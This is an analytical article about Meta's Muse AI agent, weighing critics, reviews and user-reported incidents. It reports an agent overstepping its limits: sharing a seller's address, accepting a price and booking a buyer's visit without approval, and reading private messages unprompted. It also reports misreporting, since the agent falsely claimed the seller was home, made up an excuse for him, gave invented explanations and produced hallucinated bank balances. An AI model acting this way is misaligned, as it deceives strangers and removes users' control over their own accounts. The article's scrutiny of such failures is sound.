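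His argument doesn't depend on the failures. In a passage Heer quotes, he looks at his to-do list and sees his work, hobbies, health and future, all made up of little tasks he has to do one at a time. He asks what would be left of his life if a computer did every one of them. But he is glad to have his washing machine, which has cut six hours of hard labour to ten minutes. So he accepts that some tasks are worth handing over, and he needs a reason to treat a landscaper differently from the laundry.

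His reason is that some chores teach people things or bring them into contact with others. When a branch fell in Johnson's garden, she could have learned to use a chainsaw, asked a neighbour for help, or found someone who deals with trees. But Muse's email to a landscaper was a way of doing the last of these. Learning to use a chainsaw is also poor advice for some of the older Americans who use Muse, or for a parent with three children to collect from school.

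Foster is more convincing about Tan's ceramic bowls. Tan describes buying them secondhand as one of his favourite pastimes, and Muse offered to do it for him. But Radochia, who collects old electronics, was happy to give up half an hour of searching every evening as long as he could still choose what to buy. Collectors differ in how much they enjoy the search, so a columnist can't decide for them whether Muse should do it.

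Mark Zuckerberg's answer to this kind of criticism is that agents will "free up time for the things you enjoy", according to an essay quoted by the Associated Press. Johnson, however, spent a morning crossing items off her list and then the next few hours chatting with Muse about her garden and about camping trips she probably won't take. It was a beautiful day, and she wished she had spent it outdoors. She describes only one day, and she might have wasted it some other way without Muse. Still, reviewers measuring how much time Muse saves should also count the time spent talking to it.

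Heer, who found little on his own list for Muse to do, also objects to Meta's plan to take a fee from purchases. He calls the fee another layer of "rent-seeking" and imagines a disappointing DoorDash sandwich that costs about $50. Meta has described the fee only as small. A 2% fee, for example, would add 50 cents to a $25 order even if the customer paid all of it, so the fee alone would not account for a $50 price.

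Even he liked one of Meta's examples, a video about someone locked out of their car in Croatia. That example may be the best reply to the charge that Muse is not worth using. A person stranded abroad won't grow much by looking for a locksmith in a language they can't read. Someone could sensibly save Muse for such occasions and still water the plants and choose the bowls themselves.

Another objection is that people don't want an assistant from Meta at all. Social Media Today argued on 10 September that the public had repeatedly rejected the company's attempts, beginning with an assistant called M in 2015. Muse's millions of downloads suggest that this attempt is different, although many users soon stopped opening the app. *Muse is having a moment* (Newton, 2026), published in Platformer on 22 September, asks whether consumer agents are the future or a mirage. Only paying subscribers can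 read Newton's answer, and the title alone isn't enough to place him on either side.

### An advertising company with access to the inbox

Bode objects mainly to Meta itself. In his 29 September column, he calls it a "violently-unethical online ad monopoly" and attacks the idea of handing it everyday tasks. He points to a long history of terrible decisions, a chief executive whom nobody can fire, and the unregulated trade in personal data. If he is right, Meta's repeated assurances about privacy deserve little weight, because users cannot hold the company to them.

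Bode's claim that agents basically have access to everything on a person's computer is closer to the truth for someone running OpenClaw on their own machine than for a Muse user. Muse runs in Meta's cloud and works mainly through the accounts a user connects. However, it also has a Mac app, and Bode cites a serious security flaw in it.

On 11 September, Futurism advised readers to "Stay far away" from Muse. *Meta Releases Uber-Creepy AI Chatbot as Its Platforms Crumble* (Tangermann, 2026) begins with AI-generated videos of violent child abuse that Futurism had found on Facebook. The videos are evidence of how Meta polices its social networks, not of how well it isolates a virtual machine. But they have some bearing on whether Meta enforces its own rules, which matters because only such a rule keeps its staff out of users' Muse data.

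Tangermann takes his evidence about Muse from Emma Roth's review, the first of two in The Verge. Roth had linked her Gmail and Amazon accounts, and Muse worked out which state she was in while visiting her family. It told her it had used the shipping address on an Amazon order. It also listed her interests in far more detail than the advertising topics in her Instagram settings.

Roth could have kept her location from Muse by not connecting her Amazon account, so in that instance the agent used access she had given it. Searching for her family on the open web would have been more sinister.

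Other critics worry more about how Meta will profit from Muse than about the information it has. Ariana Bindman called Muse a "parasite" in an SFGate column on 18 October. Downes's (2026) summary in *Mark Zuckerberg's new toy is a parasite* includes a 2013 remark by the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff that marketers are Facebook's real customers and its users are the product.

Meta has a fairly good answer to Rushkoff. Muse carries no advertising, Meta promises to keep Muse's data out of its advertising systems, and Zuckerberg expects to earn money from transactions. If Meta keeps to this plan, it will depend on people finding Muse useful enough to buy things through it. Transaction fees would create a different temptation, though, because Meta would earn money if Muse helped Johnson buy a tent but not if it suggested borrowing one from a friend.

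Gear Live (2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is that users have to rely on Meta to police itself. Sentinel, the agent that checks what Muse does, is Meta's software on Meta's server, and Meta also writes the record that users would consult if they suspected something was wrong. The strongest reply is the encryption promised for the Confidential VM, but the objection stands until Meta releases it.

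Encryption would not settle every question of trust, because people have to rely on Meta's competence as well as its intentions. A company that never read anyone's mail could still ship an app with a security flaw, or an agent that a malicious web page can fool. Reuters reported that Meta launched Muse despite concerns inside the company that the technology mismanages its access (Paul, 2026, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*). Those concerns are stronger evidence about Meta's competence than Bode's opinion of Zuckerberg, since they came from people in a position to know the product.

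Favourable reviewers can say less in reply. Ulanoff liked what Muse did with his data, but he could not have seen what happened to it afterwards. His satisfaction is evidence that the access was useful to him, but not that it was safe.

### Whether Muse does its job

Bode also writes that Muse neither works well nor is secure, citing other people's bad experiences. Only one of these, a YouTuber's account of Muse handling his Facebook Marketplace sales, is mainly about a job done badly. The rest concern security flaws and private messages, problems an agent could have even if it did every task correctly. Bode suggests that the mainstream press isn't necessarily interested in whether Muse works, but the reviews in The New York Times and The Verge both reported tasks it could not do.

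Roth's test also makes it harder to argue that Muse is both useless and invasive. Muse unnerved her because it had correctly connected a parcel with a family visit, and a less capable agent would have been less creepy.

If Meta fixed every failed login and payment, Foster would still want people to deal with their own branches, and Tangermann would have more reason to worry, because people would connect more accounts to an agent that never failed. If Muse failed at everything, neither man's argument would be stronger. Foster can argue about a good life from the whiteboard on his desk, and Bode can judge Meta by its history, but neither method can show how often Muse buys the wrong ticket, because that requires having it buy tickets.

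The best reply to the claim that Muse does not work comes from people who gave it jobs. Jones wrote in Tom's Guide that he was happy with all ten of the tasks he automated. Ulanoff reported in TechRadar, which also ran Moore's column, that Muse sent his email. Siegler called it Meta's first product in a long time that he really liked using. Sargent also went a little further into shopping than the six jobs he wrote up suggest. According to the description of his TWiT episode, *The AI That Does the Thing*, Muse filled a shopping cart and stopped for his approval, which is short of a completed purchase.

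These results suggest that "it doesn't work" is too sweeping, but they don't show that Muse is reliable. On 12 October, more than a month after the launch, *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel* (Wright, 2026) reported that it still got "hung up on some basic tasks". Wright is as sarcastic as many of the columnists, and jokes about giving dangerous products a cartoon mascot, but his article is better evidence about performance than their columns because he asked Muse to help with a trip and reported what happened.

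## Single incidents reported by users

Bode's claim that Muse doesn't work is based on other people's bad experiences. Muse's admirers can point to single incidents too, including a $250 flight credit. Most of these stories come from users who posted because something surprised them, so outsiders seldom know exactly what the users asked for or which settings they chose. The evidence for the best-known failures is much better than the evidence for the successes, mainly because journalists investigated the failures.

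### A flight credit and time on hold

On 23 September, Mashable published a list of ten ways to use Muse. According to ClawBeat's AI-written summary, *10 ways to use Metas Muse AI app* (2026), Muse secured a credit after a seven-hour delay. It also waited on hold for customer service, then connected the user to a human representative.

ClawBeat doesn't name the passenger or the airline, and doesn't mention anyone checking the credit. Checking would be easy, since the airline presumably sent the passenger a confirmation. The story is plausible, but it is an anonymous, secondhand claim.

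Even if the story is true, Muse may only have had to ask, because some airlines give credit for a long delay to passengers who request it. That is still useful, since many people never get round to asking. The story would be better evidence for Meta's claim that Muse can negotiate if the airline had refused at first.

The hold call is easier to believe, because Tan described nearly the same thing with his dental insurer.

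A week later, Elton Jones collected ten more successes in Tom's Guide's *I scoured Reddit for Muse AI use cases*. He mentions a flood of tweets and Reddit threads from people "bragging about the greatness" of Muse. Such stories often reach readers because someone wants to brag, so a passenger whose airline ignored Muse's request may not post at all. ClawBeat calls the early reception "overwhelmingly positive" and mentions users sharing their successes, but users who share successes can be expected to sound positive.

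### Ten dollars for a keyboard

*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a small Logitech keyboard as an experiment. The keyboard was listed on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for second-hand goods. Robb is probably the YouTuber whose Marketplace sales Bode mentioned, so the two accounts probably describe the same failure.

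Markus Brinsa's blog Chatbots Behaving Badly gives the fullest account of the set-up. Robb was asking 15 Canadian dollars. He gave Muse his address for pickup, the times a buyer could come and the ways to pay, and told it to keep its messages "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" rather than "Allow One Time".

On Saturday 26 September, a man named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still for sale. Muse replied at once from Robb's account that it was, accepted Usman's offer of $10, and sent him the street address of Robb's building. CSDN's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, a Chinese account based partly on screenshots that Robb posted, adds that Muse and Usman agreed on a pickup between eight and ten that evening.

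Usman drove for half an hour with his wife and daughter and arrived at about 9:15. He wrote that he was outside and sent a photograph of the door. At 9:27, Muse replied, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and did not know that anyone was coming. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

At 10:27, Robb's account sent Usman an apology saying that Robb had got "tied up". CSDN thinks Robb wrote this message himself. But Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the first message Robb wrote himself came 24 hours later and explained that Muse had taken over his account. The Guardian's version is more convincing, because Robb would hardly have apologised for being busy if he had not known about the appointment. If it is right, Muse gave false information about where Robb was and then made up an excuse for him.

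The Guardian read messages from the exchange and spoke to Usman, who had thought all along that he was writing to Robb. The newspaper apparently got Muse's release date wrong by two weeks, but that doesn't affect the content of the messages. The evidence for this case therefore consists of the screenshots and the accounts of both the seller and the buyer, while the flight credit has no comparable support.

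### What Robb had allowed

Robb had agreed to part of what Muse did, and some of the rest is open to argument.

| What Muse did | What Robb had told it or expected |
|---|---|
| Answered the buyer | He allowed this with "Allow Always" |
| Sent his address | He entered it as the pickup location, but says he never gave permission to share it |
| Accepted $10 | He expected Muse to ask him first |
| Arranged a visit | He had supplied pickup times, but expected another approval request |
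| Wrote that he was there | He gave no such instruction, and he was out |
| Sent the address again | He says he had told Muse to stop |

Sharing the address is the easiest part of Muse's conduct to defend. A buyer can't collect a keyboard without knowing where to go, so a human helper with the same instructions might well have sent the address once the two sides had agreed on a price. But a sensible helper would also have told Robb that somebody was coming at nine, which would have spared Usman the journey. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), Muse sent Robb no alert about the sale or the visit.

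When Robb asked for an explanation, Muse replied that it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to give out the address. It added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." A language model can invent a reason for something it did earlier, so Muse's explanation isn't proof of what went wrong, but it does fit the settings Robb had chosen.

"Allow Always" doesn't excuse the claim that Robb was there. He had asked only for a human-sounding style, though that request may have made such a reply more likely. The reply also did practical harm by keeping a family waiting another 11 minutes.

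Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that Robb then told Muse to stop sharing the address, asked friends to test it, and found that it sent the address again. This is the most worrying part of the report because misunderstanding a button would not explain it. It is also the least supported part, because it depends on Robb's word. Perhaps the saved pickup location and the standing permission stayed in force after he gave the new instruction. Anyone with a Marketplace listing and a friend willing to help could repeat the test.

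David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, replied publicly that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had repeatedly found that Muse was following users' direct instructions. Meta also says that Muse usually asks for permission (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Neither statement explains what happened to Robb. Both could be true of his case, since Muse asked for permission once and then treated his answer as covering everything that followed.

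Singleton contacted Robb and they later spoke. Robb has since put some of the blame on the permission settings, and thinks a user could easily miss the prompt. He and Usman made up. The Reuters journalist Paul (2026) reports in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. That is a heavy responsibility, since a seller might press the button without much thought.

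Usman had no settings to check, had not agreed to deal with an agent, and had no way of knowing that he was dealing with one. Including the drive home, he must have lost more than an hour, which a reviewer who measured only the time Muse saved its user would have missed. Meta could reduce this problem by having Muse tell buyers that an AI is answering.

### The text messages on a Mac

Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported in September that Muse had read private messages from Apple's Messages app on his Mac without being asked. He says he had not given Muse the access it needed to do this. That makes his complaint more serious than that of The Verge's reviewer, who was uneasy about how much Muse worked out from accounts she had connected.

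At first, Muse seemed to have picked up the text by monitoring notifications, the small previews that appear on a screen when a message arrives. ClawBeat's *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Futurism article, reports this explanation. The summary adds that Singleton tried to clarify how the scanning worked, but doesn't quote him.

By the end of the month, Meta had denied that Muse could have read the messages without Aten's consent. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, wrote that Muse can't read Messages unless the user turns on both the Messages Connector and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app read files macOS otherwise protects.

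Singleton described the steps in more detail, according to IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026). The user first gives Muse Full Disk Access and confirms this in the Mac's settings, after which the Muse app restarts. The options for how much access Muse has to Messages are greyed out until then. Singleton argued that even a bug in Muse could not get around the protection in macOS. Aten, however, reported that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read his messages.

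Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested part of Meta's claim with his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs without the extra restrictions of Apple's sandbox. He added code that tried to open the database where Messages stores texts, and macOS blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through Terminal, which might already have Full Disk Access. The Mac displayed a permission request, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

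Reece concluded that Muse almost certainly doesn't read the Messages database without permission. He also thinks Muse made up its initial explanation about reading notifications. His test is good evidence about the database, and he has no obvious reason to protect Meta, whose privacy record he criticises in the same post. But an app doesn't need the database if it can get the text from somewhere else.

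In November, Reuters testers asked Muse to read messages in another messaging app, Signal, on an Apple laptop. Muse read them using screenshots and the Mac's accessibility tools rather than a Connector. Those tools let one program read and operate what another displays, so that people with disabilities can use the computer.

Something similar may have happened to Aten. If he had allowed Muse to take screenshots, it could have captured a message on his screen even with Full Disk Access off. A screenshot can also include a notification, so Muse's first explanation might have been roughly right. This is only a guess, because the Reuters test was done about two months later with a different app, and the testers had asked for the messages.

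Still, Stone's statement now looks too confident. He described the official way for Muse to read messages, but the test suggests there was at least one other way to access text on a Mac. To settle the dispute, Aten or Meta would need a record of what Muse did that day and of every permission it had at the time. Reece points out that this is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

The same test may give a different result today. Apple changed macOS in the week of the Reuters report, after Aten's column, to give people more control over the data agents use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026), the update restricted the accessibility route and added permissions meant for agents. Apple evidently saw a problem, but the change doesn't show what Muse did on Aten's machine.

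### Signal messages and strange bank balances

Reuters ran its tests because of a complaint from inside Meta. An employee who had Muse on her personal phone received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal. She wrote to colleagues that she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps. One replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

In the Reuters tests, Muse read Signal messages from the notifications on an Android phone, so it did not have to break Signal's encryption. An iPhone blocked the same request. Signal encrypts messages, but the recipient's phone still has to display the text, often in a notification, where any app with access to notifications can read it. Android users who are worried about this can set Signal to leave the text out of its notifications.

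Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. The employees' experience is hard to reconcile with the word "explicitly". Someone may accept a request for notifications during set-up, expecting Muse to remind them of a meeting, without realising that it covers every private message that appears on the phone. Meta could then truthfully say that the user had agreed, even if nobody had mentioned Signal to them.

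Roberts also called the examples "isolated incidents". That description doesn't fit the Signal case well, since the testers reproduced the access on two kinds of device. But they had asked Muse to read the messages, while the employee had received her reminder unprompted. The tests show that Muse could read Signal on devices set up this way, but not how often it did so without being asked.

Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour. Staff reported messages about childcare they had not requested and products they had not ordered. One man who used Muse for weather and tides on his fishing trips received two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with Muse, and he feared the balances were somebody else's.

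Roberts said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Their precision is little evidence that they were, because a language model can invent $2,722.58 as easily as $2,700. Only Meta could search its records for a user who had those two balances that day.

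If the balances were real, Muse had shown one customer's financial information to another, which Meta promises can't happen because each user's agent has its own virtual machine. Invented balances wouldn't break that promise, but they could still hurt someone who trusted them. For example, a person with $300 in the bank might pay a bill after reading that they had $2,700.

CSDN writes that people could get Muse to reveal the complete file system of its virtual machine, including internal documents and the plain-text files where it stores memories. Meta again pointed to the virtual machine's isolation, replying that this did not mean anyone had reached its infrastructure or another user's data. If each user could see only their own machine, this was much less serious than a leak between accounts.

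### What happens to information after an agent has it

Concern about such incidents soon spread beyond the technology press. On 29 September, the day after the Guardian's story about Robb, Global News' *Meta's AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears. What to know* (2026) reported that experts were worried about data privacy. In October, Sataua's article in Fortune quoted two academics who explained the risks in more detail.

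Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". She said the risk depends on which keys a person hands over. This fits the Signal case well, because the employee had apparently granted access without noticing. It fits Robb's case less well, because he knew that Muse had his address, and the trouble came from what Muse did with it.

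Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto is more concerned about data the agent has already seen. Someone who connects a credit card also gives the agent all the past transactions, which it can read within seconds. The user can disconnect the card later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen. Bagheri adds that it can be unclear how developers store old data. Users can tell Muse to forget things, so the useful question for Meta is what it deletes from its own systems when they do.

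Both remarks also apply to other agents. An agent from OpenAI, for example, would need access to an account before it could help with that account, and would have seen the contents by the time the user changed their mind. Bagheri's point is a good reason to start with one or two services, which protects the user better than connecting everything and removing some of it later.

Other people's information is harder to protect this way. The employee's sister used an encrypted service and had not installed Muse, but her message still reached it. She couldn't have prevented that by being careful with her own permissions.

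### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

One well-documented incident is enough to show that something can happen. Robb's sale shows that Muse can give a stranger an address without first checking with its user, and one confirmed flight credit would show that it can get money from an airline. But neither case is enough to predict what will happen to a new user.

If two million people each gave Muse one errand a day, and it did something alarming once in 100,000 errands, there would be 20 alarming incidents a day, or 600 a month, which is enough to supply newspapers with stories. If it happened once in 1,000 errands, there would be 60,000 a month. The number of articles might be much the same, because editors lose interest in repeated stories of the same kind. But someone who used Muse for one errand a day would face such an incident about once in 274 years at the lower rate, and once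 in less than three years at the higher rate.

The posts from Meta's staff don't solve this problem. Many came from a group for reporting faults, which would contain complaints even if Muse nearly always behaved well. Reuters counted only the posts it had seen, and there may be others. If 20,000 employees had used Muse and 24 had reported something like this, that would be about one in 830 over ten weeks. Nobody outside Meta knows how many employees used Muse, and some will have ignored a strange message without reporting it.

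Meta is in a better position to work out a rate. It could take a random sample of Marketplace sales that Muse handled and ask the sellers whether they had approved the price and knew that a buyer was coming. If it sampled just 300 sales and every seller answered yes to both questions, the true rate of such incidents would probably be below 1%, by the rule of three.

Anyone deciding whether to ask Muse for a flight credit would need the same kind of sample. If 50 delayed passengers had asked and only one had received $250, that passenger could still have posted about it, and Mashable's list could have looked the same.
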